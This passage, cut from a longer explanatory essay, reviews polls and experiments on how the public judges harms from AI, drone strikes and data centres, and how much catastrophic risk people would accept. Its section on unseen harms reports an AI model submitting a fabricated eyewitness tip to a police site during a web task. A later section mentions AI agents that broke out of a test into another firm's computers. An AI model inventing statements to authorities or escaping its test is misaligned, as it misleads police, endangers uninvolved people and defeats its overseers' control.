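Across all levels, claimants gave 9 percent less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did, and 51 percent less to speed. The difference on speed is surprising, because claimants are the ones who have to wait for the money. Careless answers could explain some of both differences, because they make every effect look smaller, but they should shrink both effects by a similar proportion. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may prioritise other factors that non-claimants fail to recognise. The conjoint cannot show whether one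 of these is a dislike of AI itself, because both options in each pair were AI programs.

### Guessing the other group's answers

Non-claimants could still represent claimants' interests if they knew what claimants wanted. To test this, Dong and colleagues randomly assigned some participants in each survey to answer from the other group's point of view. In the first survey, non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8. In Britain, non-claimants overestimated by 4.2 points, while claimants underestimated by 0.9, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

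Together, these errors and the gaps between the groups show how far each group changed its answers when it took the other's perspective. The table gives approximate average scores relative to claimants' own answers.

| Who answered | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants, as themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Claimants, as non-claimants | +1.1 | +4.8 |
| Non-claimants, as claimants | +6.4 | +4.2 |
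| Non-claimants, as themselves | +5.9 | +5.7 |

American non-claimants gave practically the same answers when they took the role of claimants as when they answered for themselves. British non-claimants in the claimant role moved about a quarter of the way towards claimants' real views, while British claimants in the opposite role moved most of the way towards non-claimants' views. The title of the study's preprint, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), refers to the tendency to assume that other people share one's own opinion, which describes the non-claimants well.

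Dong and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric insight, in which one group understands the other better than the other understands it. They point to theories that people with less power have more reason to learn how the powerful think. The British survey supports the idea, and the researchers had preregistered the prediction that non-claimants would guess badly. The first American survey, which was exploratory, hardly supports it. Only about 95 claimants took the other role, too few to distinguish between the errors of 6.4 and 4.8 points. The conjoint results are mixed. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy, while claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their concern for accuracy by 8 percentage points.

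The wording may also partly explain the British claimants' success. To answer as a non-claimant, a claimant had to consider a stranger's application instead of her own. If she was more relaxed about a stranger's application, her answers would have moved toward those of non-claimants even if she had no insight into what they think. Asking her what score the average non-claimant would give would avoid this problem.

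British participants had only a weak financial incentive to guess well. They earned 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of the other group's average, on top of £1.60 for taking part. An answer that was 4.2 points too high would still have earned the bonus, so the payment did little to discourage an error of that size. More importantly, the researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon. An agency therefore cannot assume that officials with some personal experience of welfare will know what claimants want.

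The British survey also tested whether a right of appeal would make AI more acceptable. Some participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the program rejected them. They believed this, but it had no significant effect on their preferences, and the margin of error rules out anything more than a small effect. Some may have thought that an appeal would take too long to help someone who needed the money immediately. The experiment gives little reason to expect that adding an appeals process would win people over, although claimants may need one anyway.

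### Who counts as an exposed worker

Researchers can identify people who claim a benefit more easily than workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. If a poll counts workers as exposed because they fear losing their jobs to AI, the comparison is circular, since that fear is already an opinion about AI. For a fair comparison, researchers would sort people by the tasks they do at work, ask everyone whether employers should be allowed to use AI for those tasks, and compare the answers of those who do them with everyone else's. They would also have to separate workers whom AI helps from those it replaces, because an average across both groups would not represent either. For example, one translator may use AI to take on more clients, while another who does the same work loses clients to it.

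### Neighbours of data centres

Data centres hold the computers on which companies train and run AI models. People who live nearby face noise, heavy water use and possibly higher electricity bills, whether or not the AI makes mistakes. Researchers can identify these people by where they live, but research on public opinion about data centres is still limited, according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026).

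Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, used a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 American adults in January 2026 to compare people living within five miles of an existing or planned data centre with everyone else. The two groups had similar views of how data centres affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs, so on this evidence the national average represents the views of people living nearby well.

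But the neighbours in this comparison include both people who live near a working data centre and people who live near only a planned one. Most existing data centres are in urban areas, where a resident may never notice one four miles away, while two thirds of the planned ones are in rural areas. About 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre, and only another 4 percent live that close to a planned one alone, so this second group makes up less than a tenth of the neighbours. If they were 20 points more hostile than the rest, they would shift the neighbours' average by only about 2 points. Claimants barely affect a national poll for the same reason, because they are a small share of the sample.

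Many people who live near a data centre also do not seem to know it. In a Milltown Partners poll of 6,872 registered voters, 23 percent thought that there might be a data centre near their home, including 8 percent who were sure. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) reports the poll as showing that only 8 percent of opponents live near one. That figure depends on what people know about their area, and it is weak evidence about the effect of distance without the equivalent figure for supporters. Milltown Partners also advises leading AI companies (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026), which have an interest in showing that the opposition isn't local.

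An April 2026 poll covered places with disputed projects in more detail. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,003 registered voters, plus extra interviews in particular kinds of county. America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns for climate action, commissioned the poll.

| Voters | Favourable to data centres | Unfavourable | Not sure |
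|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Rural counties with contested data centres | 34% | 46% | 20% |

With 272 voters in the rural group, chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point difference in unfavourable views. But the pollsters counted a county as contested if, for example, people had opposed a data centre or the local government had stopped one. Such counties would be expected to have more opponents, so the difference does not show that a nearby project turns people against data centres. Rural voters may also be more hostile even in counties without projects. Counties with upcoming data centres are a better test because nobody selected them for their opposition, and voters there resembled the nation. Counties are large, though, so many of these voters will live far from the site.

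The poll also found that voters supported building data centres in the United States by 43 to 34 percent, but opposed building them in their own community by 44 to 35 percent. Imagining being exposed clearly mattered here, whereas American non-claimants did not become any warier when they imagined applying for welfare. If anything, a person who objects to a data centre in her own town might overestimate how much people in other towns object to theirs, which would be the opposite of the error that non-claimants made. The poll can't settle this, because it asked voters about their own communities and not about what they thought other people wanted.

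One reason distance seems to matter so little may be that people asked about data centres are judging the AI industry rather than the building. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but answered questions about data centres by judging the AI industry. Opinion in Virginia fits this explanation. In 2023, 69 percent of voters there said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that support has since collapsed throughout the state, including in regions far from the large cluster outside Washington.

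National opinion has also changed since Pew compared neighbours with everyone else. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that the share of Americans who think data centres are mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in the summer. Neighbours' views may have changed at a different rate from other people's, so the January comparison may no longer hold.

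A broad poll could miss feelings that residents describe in interviews. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites research in which American residents said they were surprised by how quickly their area was changing and felt hopeless about keeping the quality of life they had expected. To find out how common such feelings are, researchers could survey people within a mile or two of a proposed site before and after its announcement, along with people in similar towns that no developer had chosen. They could also pay people elsewhere to predict the residents' answers, with a bonus that shrinks with every point of error.

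## Whether seeing the victims changes the judgement

Most people never meet anyone who has lost a benefit because of an algorithm or had a relative killed in a drone strike, so they rely on journalists, officials and companies to learn about such harm. Campaigners often hope that the public would object if it saw the harm.

Visibility can mean that people know about the deaths at all, or that they see who died. If a strike kills a family and no reporter reaches the village, the public abroad doesn't know there is anything to judge. If the deaths are reported, people may learn only that 12 civilians died, or they may also see the face of one of them and read her name. Knowing about the deaths helps people judge whether the strike was justified. A photograph adds little relevant information, so if it changes their judgement, it probably does so through their feelings.

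### Drone strikes in polls and newspapers

American polls have usually found majorities in favour of drone strikes. Sarah Kreps, writing for the political science website Good Authority, points out that the questions seldom mentioned civilians. NBC and the Wall Street Journal, for instance, asked about using drones "to kill suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists".

To test the effect of wording, Kreps randomly varied what respondents read about civilians and about the strikes' legal authority. Support was around 52 percent with the usual wording, but between 27 and 29 percent when the question raised doubts about whether the targets were combatants or about the harm to civilians. Raising doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes had no significant effect.

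Most respondents probably learned nothing new from the wording in Kreps's experiment. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists and 80 percent worried about the danger to civilians. Since only 42 percent did not approve, at least 38 percent worried about civilians and approved anyway. The wording probably worked mainly as a reminder, though some respondents may also have taken it as a hint that the strikes were wrong.

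News coverage determines how often people get such a reminder. Media researchers compared about 2,000 New York Times stories on drones from 2009 to 2016 with almost as many from Britain's Guardian. The Times mentioned civilian casualties in 14 percent of its stories, compared with 25 percent for the Guardian. It mentioned dead or injured militants in 37 percent, compared with the Guardian's 30 percent. The Times was also less likely to give personal details about civilian victims or to call them innocent. A poll question that leaves out civilians therefore resembles what Times readers usually saw, and may be a fair measure of what they thought from day to day.

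The researchers attribute the difference to journalists' loyalty to their own country. But they studied only one newspaper from each country, and the Guardian is well to the left of most of the British press. Comparing how the two papers covered British air strikes would help separate the effect of nationality from that of politics. If loyalty is the reason, the Guardian should be more reticent than the other paper about civilians killed by British forces.

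Some harm becomes known only because reporters look for it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a New York Times investigation of more than 1,300 incidents in which US-led air strikes had allegedly harmed civilians. It also describes a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians after analysts mistook objects that an aid worker was loading into a car for bomb parts. *'They didn't know or care, or wouldn't say'* (Malkani, 2026) describes how two reporters reconstructed a US drone strike in Somalia that had killed many children the year before.

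Official casualty figures may be too low. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports that the US military acknowledged far fewer casualties than local accounts suggested. A poll that quotes official figures may therefore measure tolerance for less harm than the strikes cause.

### The identifiable victim effect

Psychologists have long thought that people tend to give more help to a specific victim than to victims known only as statistics, which is called the identifiable victim effect. In 1987, the American public gave over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas, while charities struggled to raise money for thousands of starving children.

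The effect is hard to test because identifying a victim usually also reveals details such as her age or her smile, and people may respond to those instead. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by giving no personal details. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs and were known only by a number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it had yet to be drawn. In a second experiment, people were asked to donate towards a house for a needy family. They gave more when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it would do so later, although nobody learned who the family was.

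In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) used a more lifelike appeal. They paid 121 people at a university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a picture and short description of one little girl, and others read statistics about starvation in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

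| Appeal | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One girl, with a picture | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. The researchers think deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for a crowd. Their data only partly support this explanation. People who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although their feelings were more closely linked to how much they gave.

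Larger studies have since cast doubt on the whole effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2006 result and found no evidence of it. Identification accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in gifts in the original experiment, but the replication's margin of error rules out anything above 0.3 percent. An earlier review by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a very weak effect (a correlation of 0.05). The largest experiments in the review found almost none. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results, found signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and estimated that the true correlation was practically zero.

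Another well-known experiment, by Kogut and Ritov, found that people were most willing to help a single sick child whom they could identify. A later team repeated it with 1,835 Americans, who imagined giving part of a $5 payment. Neither identifying the children nor showing one child instead of eight made a clear difference.

Adding a face to a charity appeal therefore seems unlikely to do much on average. Baby Jessica's case was different because her rescue was on the news across the country, so millions of people who would never have opened a charity's letter heard about her. An identified victim may matter mainly because journalists will tell her story, even if someone already reading about the problem would react the same way to a statistic.

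Giving money to a victim also differs from judging the activity that harmed her. But Johns and Davies's newspaper experiment did ask readers to judge an air strike, and details about one victim did not change their view of it. That result is consistent with the disappointing replications.

In a further study, Small and Loewenstein found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more. If this holds for AI, naming the company behind a faulty system could affect people's judgement more than naming the person it hurt. But this line of research has replicated poorly, so the result needs retesting.

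### Victims in allied countries

Showing harm can also increase support for war. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding about allied countries comes from *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024), which reports a panel survey and four experiments. Most of this work concerned Ukraine, where US forces were not fighting.

In the first experiment, about 1,200 Americans read an illustrated article about the war. One version said that over 100,000 Ukrainian civilians had been killed or injured, many of them in Russian attacks on homes, schools and hospitals. The other described the situation only in general terms. Reading about the casualties raised support for US aid by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans. In a nationally representative sample of 800 people, the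 increase was 0.18 points.

In another experiment, all participants read about 100,000 casualties, but some were told the victims were civilians and others that they were soldiers. Support was 0.22 points higher when the victims were civilians. This version had no pictures, so people evidently do not need to see victims to respond to them. However, none of the experiments used very distressing images, and Kraitzman and colleagues consider the effect of such images an open question.

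They attribute the increase in support to empathy. In the representative sample, reading about civilian casualties raised empathy by 0.68 points, and each additional point of empathy went with 0.48 points more support. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.68\times 0.48\approx 0.33$$

which is more than the 0.18 points by which support actually rose. Chance could account for the mismatch. But it could also mean that people who already supported Ukraine felt more empathy for Ukrainians, in which case empathy explains less than the calculation suggests. The researchers showed that their account fits the data better than two alternatives, but this cannot rule out such a common cause.

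In the final experiment, a conjoint with 300 people, each respondent saw ten pairs of invented wars between a US ally and a US adversary and chose which ally should get more American support. Raising an ally's civilian casualties from none to 100,000 made respondents about 40 percentage points more likely to choose it. Civilian casualties in the adversary country made no significant difference.

The tables that respondents read attributed the adversary's casualties to the ally, yet respondents did not noticeably withdraw support from an ally that had harmed more civilians. The researchers asked only about empathy for the allied countries, so respondents may still have felt some for those civilians. The experiment also included no neutral country, so it is unclear whether people ignore all victims outside their alliances or only those on the enemy's side.

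These findings suggest that people's response to being shown harm depends on who caused it and who suffered it. News of civilian deaths reduced support for American drone strikes in Kreps's experiment and increased support for American military aid in the experiments on Ukraine. In both cases, respondents turned against whoever was killing civilians, but they did not when an ally killed civilians on the other side. Pictures of people killed by an AI targeting system might therefore reduce Americans' support for their own army's use of the system but do little to reduce their support for an ally that used it.

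### Headlines and campaign messages about AI

News about AI describes both harm that has already happened and catastrophes that may never happen. Some critics fear that attention to possible catastrophes distracts people from existing harm. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits.

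Headlines about catastrophe increased people's fear of catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about threats to humanity's survival.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about catastrophic risk and present harms at the same time. But newspaper space and legislative time are limited, so catastrophic risk could still crowd out present harms in the news or in politics. The experiments also measured how worried people were, not how much risk they would tolerate.

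In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) came last.

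Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete, immediate harm, but their themes also differ in other ways. A message about jobs concerns something that could happen to the reader, who may also think it much more likely than extinction. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of how easily people picture a harm from the effects of who would bear it and how probable it seems.

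One result suggests that vividness can backfire. The least successful message on mental health was a first-person line about an AI therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the mental health theme would have scored about average. Plain statements of risk also worked better than emotional storytelling for the jobs and children themes.

The method also makes people choose between messages, so it ranks the messages but doesn't show that any of them would make people act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw AI's effect on jobs as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They chose the messages themselves, and another team could have written a better one about existential risk.

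According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. This single rise in searches could have other causes, and people who search for regulation may not support it. Still, it fits the suggestion that identified victims matter mainly because they draw attention to a problem.

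### A harm that nobody outside the company could see

Crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen on public streets, but many errors by AI systems leave no visible trace. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

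The tip arrived on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached homicide investigators. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right about the outcome here, since no detective followed the tip. But the tip could have raised the hopes of a murder victim's relatives or harmed anyone who fit the description, and none of them had any way of knowing about the danger. The police have not said which murder the tip concerned, so the relatives may still not know.

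For almost three months, no poll could have measured what the public thought of this incident. Public reactions to AI depend partly on which harms companies look for and disclose, and incident-reporting laws try to reduce the number that go unreported. A vignette experiment could test whether people also object to the delay itself. All respondents would read about the same false tip, but some would read that the company reported it the next day and others that it took 81 days. If respondents judged the company more harshly for the delay, a survey that describes only the damage would overstate their tolerance.

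### Separating visibility from nationality

Foreign victims are usually less visible than compatriots, so some of what looks like indifference to foreigners could be a lack of news about them. To find out, an experiment would have to vary the victims' nationality and visibility independently and keep everything else the same.

Suppose an American company's AI-steered cargo drone crashes and kills 12 people who never agreed to the flights. Some respondents are told it crashed in Detroit, and others that it crashed in Windsor, the Canadian city across the river. In each group, some learn only the number of deaths, while others also see one victim's photograph and name. The photograph and name are the same for both cities, so the victim's apparent race and religion don't differ between them. Everyone then rates from 1 to 7 whether the company should be allowed to continue its flights. The table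 gives invented results.

| Victims | Number only | Number and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Americans | 3.8 | 3.5 |

When respondents see only the number of victims, they are 0.6 points more tolerant if the victims are foreign. When they also see a photograph, the gap shrinks to 0.1, so most of their apparent tendency to value Canadian lives less would come from not seeing the victims. If the photograph instead lowered tolerance by the same amount in both cities, the gap would stay at 0.6, and showing more pictures of foreign victims would not remove it.

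The experiment would need many participants, because it compares two differences. If *N* people are divided equally among the four versions and their ratings have a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the change in the gap is

$$\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1.7 and 4,000 participants, this is about 0.11 points. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.3 points or more, but could easily miss a smaller one.

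Another version could mention that drones sometimes crash without saying that anyone has died, to measure the effect of knowing about the deaths. A third could say that the authorities have identified the victims but give no details, as Small and Loewenstein did with the needy family. Since Canada is a close ally, researchers should also repeat the experiment with victims from a neutral country and from an adversary. The results of Kraitzman and colleagues suggest that a photograph might have less effect in those cases.

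A replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment tested something similar with charitable giving, describing some of the sick children as American and others as Russian. Showing a single child instead of a group did not increase donations to American children any more than to Russian ones. But those participants were deciding whether to help a sick child, and nobody was to blame for the illness. People may react differently to a photograph when they are deciding whether to let a company continue doing something that has already killed people.

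## What polls on AI show when everyone is at risk

A global catastrophe caused by AI could kill the people who answer polls about it. They cannot pass the danger on to foreigners, and nobody has asked for their consent. If people tolerate air strikes mainly because the victims live abroad, they should tolerate this risk much less. The same is true if they mainly object to risks that others impose on them. Recent polls show widespread worry, but most don't measure how much risk people would accept or what they would want in return.

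### American polls in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". About half of these were very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned. When asked whether AI companies should satisfy independent safety standards at the cost of slower progress, 86 percent were in favour and 9 percent against.

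Several other polls asked about the pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) describes an online survey of 1,277 adults, conducted from 17 to 20 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. The table lists these alongside a February survey from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

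| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
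| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Which of four options should US AI companies follow? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated |

Pew offered a "not sure" answer, and 16 percent chose it. The share who said AI was moving too quickly was almost the same as in the AP-NORC survey, but far fewer people chose the other two answers. This suggests that people who think AI is moving too fast are fairly sure of it, although the surveys were seven months apart.

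Support for a complete stop depends much more on the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that the technology was safe. In Quinnipiac's survey, only 30 percent chose to stop. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the choice of answers probably matters more. Someone who would prefer to slow down can still support a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it, but will choose the slowdown when it is offered.

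Before the September surveys, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a test during the summer and got into another firm's computers. In the Reuters survey, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. This news does not seem to have changed opinion much. About as many people thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March.

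### Australia and Britain

Questions about extinction can give much lower figures than 73 percent. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults from 2 to 4 October 2025. In it, 25 percent believed that AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, up from 20 percent in 2023.

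Australians don't seem much calmer about AI in general than Americans. According to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, which matches the American figure. A more likely reason for the gap is that Roy Morgan asked about extinction and set a deadline, while Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something AI could "potentially" do, with no time limit.

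Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. AI would probably come up more often today, since the survey is more than two years old. But the result suggests that many people who say they are concerned when a pollster mentions AI would not have brought it up themselves.

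### Why concern is not a limit on acceptable risk

People can be very concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, because it would be so terrible. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely human extinction was and how concerned they were about it. Among adults under 30, 62 percent were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over. The two age groups differed less on how likely they thought extinction was.

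People may also expect harm and still want the technology. *Topline questionnaire*, which the research organisation GovAI published in 2019, gives the answers of 2,000 American adults. About 47 percent of a random subset thought there was at least a 40 percent chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years, but only 22 percent of the full sample opposed developing AI. At least a quarter of the public must therefore have seen a substantial chance of widespread harm from AI without opposing its development. AI was far less capable then, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion today, but they show that people's expectations of harm can be a poor guide to what they would forbid.

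People support safety measures less when a question mentions a downside. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, shows that 76 percent wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, while 12 percent did not. When asked to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress, 54 percent chose oversight and 23 percent chose speed. Among those who gave an opinion, support fell from 86 percent on the first question to 70 percent on the second. Some of the drop may come from dislike of the government, which only the second question mentioned.

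Only 9 percent opposed safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, even though the question mentioned slower development. The question included no appealing reason to oppose them, whereas Demand Progress presented faster progress as a goal in its own right. Neither poll told respondents what people would lose by waiting. Support might be lower if the question described, for example, a cancer drug arriving five years later.

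Pollsters have more often presented the downside of caution as a loss of national advantage. In the Reuters survey, 73 percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent thought it more important to stay ahead of other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. So most people do not put their country's lead first when they are at risk themselves. But few respondents can have known how much of its lead their country would lose by being cautious, or what would happen if it lost the lead altogether.

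*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, required voters to choose between policies. They chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were an option. A forced choice shows which policy people prefer, but not how much delay or expense they would accept for it.

Questions about "humanity" also leave open whom respondents are worried about. They may be thinking of themselves, their children, other people in their country, or people who will live centuries from now. The explanations of tolerance in earlier sections predict different answers for each group, but a single question about human survival combines them.

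The Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses better wording, giving people a short briefing before asking for their opinion. Its August 2025 questionnaire describes the fear that AI programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, then tells respondents that other experts disagree. Respondents who have read both sides are less likely to be reacting to an alarming phrase, but they also need to know the benefits and drawbacks of each policy before their answers can show how much risk they would tolerate.

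### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

Few surveys seem to ask people whether they would accept a stated probability of catastrophe. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the results of one, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which covered 933 Australians in 2025. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

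The first of these results is the closest thing in the AI polls to a measure of tolerance, because it states both a probability and a benefit. It is also hard to explain by simple self-interest. Suppose a respondent expects to live for another *L* years, cares only about how long she lives, and assumes that the catastrophe would kill her at once. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, she should accept the offer when

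$$(1-p)(L+20) > L, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{20}{L+20}$$

With 40 years left, she should accept any risk below one in three. Accepting a 1 percent risk would take about seven months off her expected life in exchange for 20 more years. Half of the respondents refused, even though the offer included a solution to climate change. They may have been thinking of their children or future generations, or believed that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. Some may have doubted that AI would deliver the promised benefits.

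Others may have reacted to the word "catastrophe" rather than the number. Many people find it hard to distinguish between a risk of 1 percent and one of 0.01 percent, and might refuse both. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning each respondent a probability between, say, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, then finding where support falls below half, much as Liu and colleagues did with road deaths. If support hardly changed with the probability, it would be a mistake to read the original answers as a limit of 1 percent.

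The results on delay are harder to interpret, because waiting is a sacrifice only for people who want advanced AI. In Roy Morgan's survey, 65 percent of Australians believed that AI creates more problems than it solves, and many of them might welcome a delay even if it did nothing for safety. Age also makes motives hard to judge. A 60-year-old who votes for a 50-year delay will probably never see the benefits of advanced AI, but she will also avoid most of the risk, so her vote could be selfish or public-spirited.

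Noetel also reports that 94 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. It's unclear how a per-flight standard would apply to a single catastrophe. Someone who takes ten flights a year for 50 years has a total risk of about 1 in 60,000, and a 1 percent risk is 600 times as high. Few respondents can have had such figures in mind. They probably meant that AI should be very safe, and the question gave them no reason to ask for less.

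Expert estimates are far above either level. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 percent. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" may not mean the same thing in all these surveys. But the Australians who refused a 1 percent risk were offered guaranteed benefits, whereas AI's actual benefits are uncertain. If the experts are roughly right, at least half of the public would probably reject the terms on which companies are developing AI.

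### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Some polls, most clearly those about jobs, compare risks to the respondent with risks to other people. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey in which 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed respondents worried about losing their own job to AI. TechSpot quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, who thinks people are reluctant to "picture themselves on the losing end".

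The two answers are consistent, however. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everybody could correctly predict a decline in jobs even though nine workers in ten would keep theirs. To find out whether people are too optimistic about themselves, pollsters would have to ask respondents how likely they are to lose their own job to AI and how likely a typical worker is to do so. If the average estimate for themselves was much lower in a representative sample, people would be underestimating their own risk or overestimating everyone else's.

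People also seem warier of AI when its mistakes would affect them. A CBS News analysis of its polls found that Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis. Self-interest could explain this, but the tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake would do, whoever it affects. Pollsters could separate the two explanations by asking about the same diagnosis for the respondent, their child and a stranger.

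In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that people were more open to AI in policing and facial recognition than in decisions about jobs, loans and health care. Triantoro suggested that people see the police uses as protecting society. Another possibility is that most respondents expect to apply for a job or see a doctor but don't expect to be suspects. Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by specifying whether the cameras would scan the respondent's own street, a poorer district or foreign visitors at the border.

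Questions about children can also draw too little disagreement to be informative. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that fewer than 6 percent of Americans disagreed with requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. With so little opposition, the question can hardly show whether people protect children more than adults. A question about how many wrong marks from AI a school should tolerate would leave more room for disagreement.

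Polls on military AI often leave out who the victims would be, as Jungherr and colleagues' survey did, so they cannot show whether people would accept more errors that harm foreigners than errors that harm compatriots.

### Self-interest, lack of consent or distrust

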